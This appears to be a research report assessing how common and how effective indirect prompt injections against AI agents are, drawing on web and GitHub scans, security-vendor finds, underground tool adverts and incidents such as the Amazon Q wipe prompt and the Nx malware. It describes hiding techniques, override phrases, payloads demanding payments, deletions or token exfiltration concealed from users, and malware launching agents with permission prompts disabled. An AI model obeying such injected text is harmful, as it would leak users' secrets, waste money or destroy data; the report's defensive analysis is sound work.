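| Apparent aim | How the researchers class it | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Manipulate a reputation | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
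| Protect content or personal information | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | Underspecified | 2,632 | 121 |

More than half of the injections (8,894) are meant to cause disruption. Of these, 8,469 only request useless output, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. Just 157, on 24 hosts, contain commands to do something destructive, such as wipe a database.

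Most of the garbage requests seem much more like the work of site owners fighting scrapers than of criminals attacking companies. Disruptive text appears on 1,864 hosts, and protective text, which asks AI systems to leave the content alone, appears on 1,795. There are only 2,042 hosts altogether, so at least 1,617 must have both, or about 87% of the hosts with disruptive text. One text in the collection demands random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

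The location of the text also suggests that site owners placed most of the injections themselves. About half are in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. Normally, only the server's operator can add a header. One header, X-LLM, contains injections on 1,017 hosts, almost exactly one per host, which suggests that the owners copied a configuration or used the same software. Across the whole collection, 78.4% of injections are in the site's own content, 20.1% are in material that outsiders post on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% come from user interactions such as comments.

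Some defences test whether a bot is present, such as a job advertisement that tells any AI writing an application to begin with a phrase identifying it as a bot. Others are honeypots, or traps, that ask the agent to request a particular web address and include its model's name, so the owner learns which bots follow instructions. The researchers found 598 honeypot injections on just 18 hosts.

A defensive injection can still cause trouble for a company. If the pump firm's purchasing agent followed a supplier's instruction to produce random numbers, it might put them in an order. Security staff who counted this as an attack would be right that it did damage but would mistake the supplier's motive, which was only to annoy scrapers.

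Commercial manipulation may matter more to a company than the rare attempts at data theft. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections promoting content or products and 502 demands for positive reviews. Either kind could sway an agent that compares suppliers without its user noticing. The 13 data-theft attempts were cruder. Nine were requests for the developer's instructions to the model, and four were requests for secrets.

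### How often models obeyed

To test whether such text works, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each response by hand.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
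| HTML, including markup and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. HTML shows when an instruction is in a comment or in invisible type, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

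They warn that the low rates for HTML and full responses partly reflect failures, since long pages exceeded some models' input limits. But leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so failures don't explain most of the difference.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), followed 4.2% of injections overall and 8.0% in plain text. The overall rate was 0.6% for medium models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for closed-source ones. The closed-source group contained only GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, and the test included no models from Anthropic or Google. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but still followed it, for example by warning the user and then switching to German as instructed.

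These rates apply to summaries. The models had no tools, so they could do nothing worse than write a bad summary, and the researchers didn't test whether an agent would then act on a bad summary. An agent's standing instructions and safeguards could raise or lower the rate. Each distinct text also counts equally in the rates, although a few templates account for most injections on the web.

### Why old injections don't give a growth rate

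Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their 9,676 Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. They found copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the pages, and 5,672 of those copies (65.8%) already contained an injection. The share was 77.3% among copies from six months earlier and 93.1% among those from three months earlier.

The rise from 65.8% to 100% in a year doesn't show that injections became more common, because the researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and looked backwards. The sample excludes pages that had one in October 2024 but not in October 2025.

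Growth depends on how many pages removed an injection during the year, which the data don't show. Among the 8,620 pages, 2,948 gained an injection in that time. If no page removed one, the number of injected pages in this group grew by 52%. If 2,948 other pages removed theirs, the number stayed the same, and if more did, it fell. Growth was at most about 71%, even if every page without an archived copy was new or newly injected, but the data don't give a lower limit.

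In January 2026 the researchers reloaded the pages with injections in ordinary HTML elements and found that about 34% of those injections were gone. Some had been in job listings that had expired or forms that had changed. A few may still have been present but hidden from the automated browser, although the researchers rechecked by hand. Only about 30% of all the injections were in HTML elements, and text in a server's configuration probably lasts longer.

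The lookback shows that many injections persist, but it doesn't measure growth. To do that, someone would have to run the same search on an older snapshot and compare the totals. Google did this but did not publish the totals.

### Where the crawlers don't go

Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawlers, so it misses most social media. It also doesn't include email. A site owner can "cloak" an injection by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents and showing everyone else a clean page. A text search also misses text inside images, unfamiliar phrasings, and most languages other than English. Careful attackers are the most likely to put injections where these scans miss them, so the low sophistication that Google observed may partly reflect gaps in its scan.

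Google said in April that it would cover social media in a separate study, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The nearest substitute, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), is a master's student's paper and weak evidence. Keane counts 13,799 injections among 137,014 items on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 10%. His smaller first collection gave a rate of 18.85%, and he attributes the difference to the timing of the sample and the activity of a single account. The 18.85% figure is itself doubtful, because he reports 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%.

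Scans of the public web can miss injections like those found in job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 200,000 resumes that the recruiting company hireEZ had collected over several years. About 1% contained a hidden injection, and the share had risen noticeably in the past year or two. More than 90% of the injections gave no explicit instruction, so a search for "ignore previous instructions" would have missed them.

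The 1% rate in resumes is more than a thousand times the rate on the open web, but the two studies define injection differently. If only explicit instructions counted, the rate in resumes would be at most 0.1%, which could still be over a hundred times the web rate. A higher rate in resumes makes sense because applicants have an obvious motive and good reason to think software will read what they send. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting a job candidate on the open web.

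### A later scan of GitHub

Nakibly and Babo's study, published in November 2026, covers GitHub issues, through which outsiders can write directly to a company's agents. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public project. Many projects now have agents that sort these issues, and some of the agents hold secret keys or can run commands.

The researchers looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents, whatever its wording. Among 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, they confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI systems. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items.

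The attacks were much more targeted than those on the open web. More than half addressed a specific agent the project ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up first. One attacker hid instructions in a plausible bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool. The instructions, presented as a maintenance check, told the agent that finds duplicate reports to store a disguised copy of its access token where a later step might publish it.

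Text that project owners wrote themselves rarely contained attacks. The researchers checked introductory pages and found attacks in four of the two million most popular projects and in none of 250,000 recently created ones. This may help explain why web scans find so little theft, since most injections on the open web are also in content written by the site owner.

Hidden text aimed at AI systems can become more common without attacks increasing. From June to September 2026, the rate of all such text rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and proposed changes, mostly because of text that projects wrote for their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Eleven of the June attacks came from one account on one day, and without them June and September had four each.

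Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five models acting as the targeted agents, with dummy tools that recorded each command without running it. OpenAI's small, fast gpt-5.6-luna carried out all or part of eight attacks, and the other four models carried out none. This test is closer to real agent use than a summary test is, but each model gave only one response per attack, and the researchers had to approximate the projects' instructions and defences.

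These findings don't show how many of the attackers were criminals. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an exploit works, and several attacks targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years when they posted, which means few people had created one just for the attack. The count leaves out attacks written in visible text and covers only a small sample of comments. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and any agent that opened the issue could read them.

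## What security companies' threat hunting finds

A scan searches every page in a fixed collection, whereas threat hunting starts with a lead. An analyst at a security company notices something odd in its telemetry, the records that its products collect from customers' systems, and traces it to the page, sender or payment account responsible. A company that filters customers' web traffic or email can see attacks that never reach Common Crawl, such as a link sent only by email. Its analysts can also examine a single page line by line, which isn't feasible for 15,000 pages.

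Threat hunting can show that somebody has tried a kind of attack, and often how they built it, but not how likely a company is to face one. A security company that reports ten malicious pages rarely says how many pages its products checked, how many other leads turned up no attack, or why its analysts picked those ten. Its customers also aren't a random sample of companies.

### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

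In December 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page, written for an AI system that checks advertisements, claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert and told the system to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, analyzes this page and twelve other cases in detail.

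Of Unit 42's finds, this injection is the most plainly aimed at an enterprise agent. It tells the model to approve an advert, an instruction that an ad reviewer can act on but a shopper's assistant could do little with. The scammer's motive is also much clearer than in most injections on the public web. An advertising platform that screens adverts with a language model would normally reject a scam, so the scammer has to fool the model to reach customers.

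The attacker put 24 injection attempts on the page and hid them in different ways, so that if a filter caught one, another might still get through. Some have labels in the page's code that give a "layer" number and name the trick. These labels would help any defender who read the code, so a careful attacker would have removed them. They look like notes made by a person or a language model working through a list of published tricks.

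Unit 42 writes that indirect prompt injection "is being actively weaponized", but also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking agent. Both statements can be true if "weaponized" means only that criminals have tried the attack, which is all the public evidence shows for the scam page.

### Twenty-two techniques, few of them common

Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for building an injection. Ten are ways to place the text, and twelve are ways to word or encode it.

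| Family | Techniques | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Visual concealment | 5 | The text is on the page but too small, transparent, off-screen, the same colour as the background, or switched off in the page's styling |
| Hiding in markup | 2 | The text sits in parts of the code that ordinary software ignores, such as the attributes of a page element |
| Assembly after loading | 1 | A script builds the text once the page has opened, after some scanners have finished |
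| Web address | 1 | The text follows the # sign in a legitimate link |
| Plain sight | 1 | The text is visible, often in a footer that few people read |
| Disguised wording | 9 | Invisible characters, lookalike letters, split sentences or encoding defeat a filter that searches for phrases |
| Persuasion and format tricks | 3 | The text claims authority, repeats itself in several languages, or imitates the data format that the model is reading |

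Most of the examples come from the one scam page, and Unit 42 illustrates the web-address technique only with a demonstration by researchers. The typical injection in its telemetry was much simpler. Visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, and about three quarters of the pages had only one injection. Social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance task, made up 85.2% of the wording techniques. Split sentences and garbled text, which could get past a phrase filter, made up 1.8% each.

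Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages describe, but they imply at least 250. Addresses ending in .dev made up 4.3% of the pages and those ending in .org 4.0%. Before rounding, the gap between them was at most 0.4 percentage points. That gap represents at least one page, so one page is at most 0.4% of the total. This method can't give a maximum.

The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in only about 1% of their injections from the wider web. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. Security companies' products also look for malicious pages, so records from those products should contain more of them.

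Unit 42 also grades each injection as low, medium, high or critical. It bases the grade on the author's apparent intent, because defenders have little information about which injections succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is therefore "critical", while a personal website that tells hiring software to rate its owner "extremely qualified" is "medium". Grading by likely effects could easily reverse that order, because few agents that read web pages can delete a database, whereas hiring software exists to judge candidates. One of the "critical" pages combined its destructive commands with a demand to stop scraping, so its author may just have been a site owner angry about bots.

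### Ten payloads and a theory about tooling

Forcepoint, another security company, published a smaller collection in April 2026, the same week as Google's scan. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint's telemetry flagged for containing one of four phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" or "If you are an LLM".

Some of the ten would be dangerous if an agent obeyed them and had the tools to carry them out. One page contains a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for confirming the payment. Another uses its metadata, the descriptive tags that browsers don't display, to steer agents towards a donation link. A third contains, in text that any visitor can read, a command to delete what looks like a backup folder.

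Others look more like jokes, puzzles or self-promotion. The page that requests a secret API key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in hacking contests. One site owner forbids AI systems to discuss his page on copyright grounds and asks them to write a poem about corn instead. Another wants summaries to credit him by name, mention his consulting work and repeat the word "cows". The payload Sewani considers most technically sophisticated includes a string meant to make Anthropic's models refuse to respond, and its author labelled it "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is meant to reassure anyone who inspects the code, but a joke is the simpler explanation. None of the ten names a particular company's agent, so they would affect whichever AI system read the page.

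Sewani argues that shared templates on several domains "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". His main example is a hidden paragraph on one site. He thinks it may come from a toolkit or be a probe that attackers spread widely to find vulnerable systems. He doesn't name another site with the same paragraph or say how many he found.

Shared wording is weak evidence that an organised group wrote these pages. Forcepoint found them by searching for four stock phrases, so they would resemble each other even if their writers had no connection. People also copy from one another without belonging to a group, as site owners trying to stop scrapers seem to have done with much of the text in Khodayari and colleagues' scan.

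A shared payment account, server or login would be better evidence of a common operator, because people who innocently copied the text wouldn't share those. Help Net Security reported that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani may still be right that a tool produced some of the repeated text, but the people using it needn't be criminals. Two months earlier, Microsoft had found repeated text produced by tools whose users weren't criminals.

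### Buttons that plant a memory

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were promoting themselves by planting instructions in the memory that AI assistants keep between conversations. It called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

A business puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks it, their own assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source. Because this text appears where the user normally types, a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content wouldn't catch it.

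Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in finance, health, legal services and other industries, and one was a security vendor. Every case involved a real business, "not hackers or scammers". Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, that let website owners add such buttons with little effort, which explains why prompts from unrelated companies looked alike. An analyst with only the prompts could easily have mistaken them for an organised campaign.

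Microsoft's data cover a single 60-day period, so they can't support its claim that this is a growing trend. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants stored the instruction. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Its most alarming example is a hypothetical one, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier.

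The figures also grew as others repeated them. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, implicates "over 50 companies" in its AI-generated summary. That figure is the number of prompts, and the number of companies was 31.

The buttons work on anyone's assistant, at home or at work, but they could still cost a company money. If a buyer at the pump firm clicked one on a valve maker's website, the buyer's assistant might favour that supplier in every later comparison, and neither the buyer nor the firm's security staff would see anything that looked like an intrusion.

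An attacker could also use an assistant's memory to steal information. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a scenario in which a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions. Nothing happens at first, but days later, something the user types in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant then changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. Microsoft says the scenario is hypothetical and credits three researchers with reporting flaws behind it, so it is evidence of a weakness, not of an attack on a customer.

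Such a theft would be hard to trace because the document and the leak would be days apart. Microsoft 365 Copilot now records memory changes in the organisation's audit logs, which should make it easier to connect the two. Microsoft also says it screens text for injections before storing it and checks whether a memory change matches what the user asked for.

### A three-dollar licence

In July 2026 a third security company, Zscaler, reported pages that it traced to one GitHub account, a much stronger link than shared wording. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes ten repositories in the account, each pointing to a similar website with hidden instructions for AI agents.

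The site Zscaler examined most closely posed as the documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. Its creator filled the code with terms a programmer might search for when installing the library or fixing an error, so that the site would rank near the top of search results. This is search-result poisoning, an old method of bringing people to scam sites, and it also works on agents that use search engines.

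An agent that opened the site would find text outside the visible part of the page saying that the error came from a missing licence key, which cost $3. The site repeated the claim in JSON-LD, a structured format that websites use to describe themselves to search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents may give such data more weight than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a cryptocurrency transfer, the site would display a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam didn't depend on agents alone.

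Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the sums are small on purpose. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, he says that payments of $1 to $5 could avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. But at $3 each, an operator needs a thousand payments to make $3,000, and documentation for an obscure library seems unlikely to bring in that many.

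Zscaler's report doesn't show that any agent paid. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that its owner may have used it for earlier attacks. Transfers to such a wallet are public, so the lack of small ones is fairly good evidence that nobody, human or agent, had bought a key that way when Zscaler looked. There is no similar evidence about card payments, because outsiders can't see what reaches a Stripe account.

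The second campaign Zscaler found used a fake website for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The site's address combined DeBank's name with an unusual ending, a trick called typosquatting. Hidden text described the site as official and instructed AI systems to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login". The attackers would reach people through the agent, since users might trust a link that their assistant recommended.

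Zscaler tested whether the pages could work by building its own agent and running it on 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money.

| Site | Conditions | Models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake library | The agent has a payment tool and no spending limit | 4: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fake DeBank | The agent also sees the official site | None |
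| Fake DeBank | The agent sees other sources, but not the official site | 1: GPT-5.4 |
| Fake DeBank | The agent sees only the fake site | 1: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler says that 2 of the 26 models failed on the fake DeBank site, each under a different condition. Four models failed on the fake library, but Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so the failure rate per attempt is unknown. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the easiest model to fool in Gray Swan's competition, which lends the result some support. Zscaler describes the failures as "measurable real-world impact", but they are test results. The test used real pages, which is better than using invented ones, but Zscaler supplied the agent and the money for the test.

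Both campaigns target any agent that comes across them. The fake library is the greater concern for companies because coding agents look up libraries and errors. But a company would lose money only if it also let its coding agent make payments without approval.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a more direct attempt on a coding agent, using a file named AGENTS.md that the company Forever Security found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for a file of that name and treat its contents as instructions from the project's developers. This one resembled ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which let whoever holds them use an account without a password.

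Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage and reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It couldn't establish how the file got there, but assumes a compromised website made the browser download it. TechRadar's account doesn't make clear whether the customer's own agent ever followed the file's instructions, so the case was certainly an attempt and may have been a compromise.

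### Few attacks by email

Web scans miss email, but companies that screen email can look for injections there. Proofpoint, one of the largest, says in *Notes from Underground* that it has not yet seen hidden injections in email used regularly or on a large scale. It says most criminals still target people, and speculates that they have little reason to change because deceiving people still works so well.

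This is some of the best negative evidence available, because Proofpoint would benefit from finding such attacks. It isn't conclusive, though, since a company can count only the injections it recognises, and an email written as carefully as the one in EchoLeak might pass as ordinary business. Proofpoint's statement is also about regular or large-scale use, so it doesn't rule out a few targeted attacks.

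Other security companies have published a good deal about emailed injections, but most of it comes from their own laboratories. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a Forcepoint test on a single email summariser with no safeguards. Darktrace sent a hidden injection to an enterprise agent and reports that its own email product recognised the attack (*Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent*, 2026). Another Proofpoint post explains step by step how an email could make an assistant search an inbox and forward the results. It cites no affected customer and ends by recommending Proofpoint's detection engines.

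These tests add little to the evidence from EchoLeak, which worked against a better-defended product. Microsoft's study found 50 promotional prompts in real email traffic, but they came from businesses and required a user to click.

### Injection generators for sale

*Notes from Underground*, published by Proofpoint in July 2026, reports that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools that write indirect prompt injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, covered the research on 30 July, and Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, cited it in November. Both articles rely on Proofpoint's post, so neither is independent evidence of these tools.

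The tools generate four kinds of bait:

- **Emails** with white text on a white background, asking the agent to upload financial data.
- **PDF files**, such as an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address.
- **Calendar invitations** with the injection written as a meeting agenda. Some mail systems add an invitation to the calendar before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read it without anyone clicking.
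- **Web pages and advertisements** with the injection in places such as the text description of an image.

The first three suit enterprise agents because they arrive where office assistants work and ask for documents that companies keep. The spreadsheet request would make little sense on a public page, because visitors' agents may have no spreadsheets to send. A malicious advertisement would reach any agent that loaded the page containing it.

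The tools don't seem very advanced. White text on a white background is among the oldest tricks, and anyone with a word processor can produce it. Proofpoint notes that one sample PDF puts its instruction in a part of the file that an agent may never read. The calendar tool is better designed, since it also tells the agent to delete the injection afterwards, which would remove evidence an investigator needs.

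An advertisement shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, but not that anyone has bought it or used it successfully. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental, though "explicitly not hypothetical". This suggests that some criminals now consider injection worth preparing for. If the tools sell, email security companies should start seeing many near-identical injections, which would be much easier to count than rare, carefully written ones.

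In a later study, Bitsight, a company that monitors criminals' underground forums, analysed thousands of posts on 16 of them. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose 67% between February and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

That figure combines three topics, and two of them often have nothing to do with attacking agents. A post about agents may be about using one to break into something, like the autonomous hacking tool described at the start of the same article. Discussion of AI in general rose 45% on these forums, so mentions of the three topics rose only about 15% relative to AI discussion as a whole (1.67 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.15). Mentions of ransomware fell 49% over the same months, which Bitsight partly attributes to police takedowns and to criminals moving to closed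 channels. Forum mentions can therefore change without a matching change in attacks, so the rise doesn't mean that attacks on agents grew by two thirds.

### Companies that sell the defences

Nearly everyone who hunts for these attacks sells protection against them. Palo Alto Networks names four of its products in the opening summary of Unit 42's report. Forcepoint and Zscaler both say their products block or detect the pages they describe. Microsoft sells the assistant at risk and the tools for monitoring it, so it has reasons both to publicise the threat and to reassure customers.

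This interest affects how the companies describe their finds more than the finds themselves. Sewani writes that in all ten of his cases "a real-world action executes", but he shows only the text on each page, not an agent obeying it. A Forcepoint marketing page goes further and calls the ten payloads "working attacks", so a buyer who read only that page would reasonably assume that someone had seen them work.

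The pages themselves do exist. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all published the addresses, so other researchers could check them, and the lists overlap. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the $5,000 PayPal request. A fake running blog that tries to make agents buy a pair of shoes appears as a separate case in Unit 42's March report and as one of the ten linked sites in Zscaler's July report. The overlap helps to confirm the finds, but adding up the companies' cases would count some of them twice. It may also mean that there are few serious attempts on the public web, although companies that search for similar phrases would tend to find the same pages anyway.

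Statements that go against a company's commercial interest deserve more trust than its warnings. Unit 42 would have benefited commercially from reporting a successful attack on an AI ad reviewer, but it said it knew of none. Proofpoint, which sells email security, said it wasn't yet seeing emailed prompt injections at scale.

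## Incident reports: poisoned tools, packages and instructions

An incident report begins when a company finds damage in its systems or malicious code in its product. Investigators usually have the code, the logs or both, so they can trace an attack much further than threat hunters can. They can sometimes confirm a compromise or a loss, whereas threat hunters mostly find attempts. But the company with the best evidence decides what to publish, and the incident often embarrasses that company.

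Nearly all of the best-documented cases since mid-2025 involve tools for programmers. Most are supply-chain attacks, and most would have done much of their damage even on a developer's computer with no AI agent.

### A wipe command in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. In July 2025 someone planted a prompt in the assistant, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, then shipped the prompt to customers in version 1.84.0.

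AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub access token with excessive permissions, held by the AWS system that builds the extension from its public source code. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the next release automatically included that code. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the attacker had submitted pull requests (proposed code changes) to two public AWS repositories. One of these may have exposed the token, but AWS's bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker got it.

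The prompt described the deletions as "cleaning" the system. Its targets included local files and the customer's AWS storage buckets, virtual servers and user accounts. AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The instruction reached customers' machines but, according to AWS, never took effect, so this counts as an attempt. AWS has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can test it because the repository was public and AWS published a digital fingerprint identifying the affected version.

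McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, reports AWS's statement that no customers lost data, but criticises the company for disclosing the problem slowly. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, dates the planted prompt to 13 July, ten days before AWS published its bulletin. Johnivan also mentions speculation that a million developers could have been at risk. That figure seems to cover all Amazon Q users, and far fewer may have installed version 1.84.0.

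According to BeyondMachines, the attacker used the alias lkmanka58, contacted the news site 404 Media, and wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". If that was the real aim, the syntax error may have been deliberate.

Only the last step of this attack used an agent. Someone who can add code to an extension on programmers' computers can add ordinary code that deletes files, which is more reliable than asking an assistant that might refuse. The prompt's practical advantage was that a paragraph of English doesn't resemble the malware that security scanners search for. It was also a good way to embarrass the maker of an AI product.

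### Malware that asked the victim's agents for help

Nx is a build system, a program that assembles other programs from their parts. Developers download it 4.6 million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). At about 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, says they stayed online for just over five hours.

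The attacker got in through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically when something happens in its repository. BeyondMachines reports that on 21 August the Nx project added a script with a flaw that let an outsider hide a command in the title of a pull request. The security company Snyk estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the contribution. On 24 August a malicious change made the project's automated system send its npm publishing token to the attacker's server. The attacker could then use the token to publish new versions of Nx as if they came from the project.

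The flaw was an ordinary injection bug, in the same family as SQL injection, and the attacker didn't have to deceive an AI agent to exploit it. If Snyk is right about who wrote the script, though, an agent helped create the flaw.

The malicious versions contained a script that ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It looked for cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens for GitHub and npm, and the private keys that programmers use to log in to servers. It also checked whether the developer had the command-line agents Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the agent to search the computer for sensitive files. According to BeyondMachines, the script started the agents with settings that turn off permission requests.

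The script then used the victim's own GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the stolen data. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* says the malware encoded the files several times in base64, which anyone can decode. So other criminals could also collect the data.

Kurmi describes the use of AI tools as an addition to the theft of keys and tokens, whereas Kaspersky says the malware used them for the search itself. Either way, the attacker had code running on the computer before any agent became involved. Criminals have long used malware that searches fixed lists of locations for passwords and wallets. An agent can follow a looser description and might find a secret in an unusual place, and its activity comes from a program the developer installed on purpose. The attack could have stolen a great deal even without these advantages.

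The attack clearly caused harm. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports the loss of thousands of developer credentials, and Google later linked one of them to a much larger breach. According to The Hacker News (2026), a group that Google calls UNC6426 obtained a developer's GitHub token and used it to enter a company's AWS account. The company had configured AWS to trust requests from its GitHub workflows, and the group abused that trust to create a new administrator role. Within 72 hours, the group had completely breached the company's cloud environment, where it copied stored files and destroyed data in live systems.

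The cloud breach required a stolen token and would have worked the same way whether an agent or an ordinary script had found it. Google's attribution also doesn't establish who attacked Nx, because the stolen data were in public repositories, where UNC6426 could have picked up a token that someone else had stolen.

### An email tool with a hidden recipient

The publisher of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code in September 2025 that copied data out. The attack involved no malicious prompt. Help Net Security calls postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server that researchers had caught in the wild.

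Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* summarises a Cisco report that describes an unnamed package, which appears to be the same one. The package imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to an address the attacker controlled.

If the pump firm's purchasing agent had used this server, every reply it sent could have leaked even if the agent made no mistakes. The agent would address an email to the supplier, and the email tool would add another recipient. A filter for injected instructions would find nothing, because there were none. A rule that allows replies only to approved recipients would also fail if the firm enforced it before the tool ran. An employee who approved each message would see only the supplier's address. The firm would have the best chance of catching the extra recipient if it checked mail as it left its systems,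 or inspected each new version of the server before installing it.

The attack reached agents because MCP servers are built for them, but the same line of code would work in any email library. Anyone who sent real mail through the altered version was compromised. In its two accounts, Help Net Security doesn't report how many organisations did so or identify anyone who lost money as a result, so the scale of the harm is unknown.

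### Malicious skills and project files

The open-source assistant OpenClaw has a public skills marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware, reported malicious packages that posed as OpenClaw skills. According to Help Net Security, they found backdoors, droppers (which install further malware), infostealers (which collect passwords and similar secrets) and remote access tools.

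Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, confirms that attackers distributed such packages. It describes the method as opportunistic and doesn't give the number of victims. The public evidence therefore shows only attempts, although some users may well have installed the skills. OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on ClawHub and block those it flags as malicious.

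Malicious code in a skill is much like malicious code in any other download, except that OpenClaw often has wide access to the computer. A skill's written instructions, however, can do harm only if an agent follows them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a skill file that instructed the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance", and not to mention this to the user. (An API key lets a program use an online service, usually at the key owner's expense.) Competitors in Gray Swan's contest also had to hide their attacks from the user to win a prize.

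That file had been on VirusTotal for nearly two months without any antivirus scanner flagging it. Conventional scanners look for harmful code, so they can miss a paragraph of text that asks for keys. VirusTotal now uses a language model to describe what such files would make an agent do.

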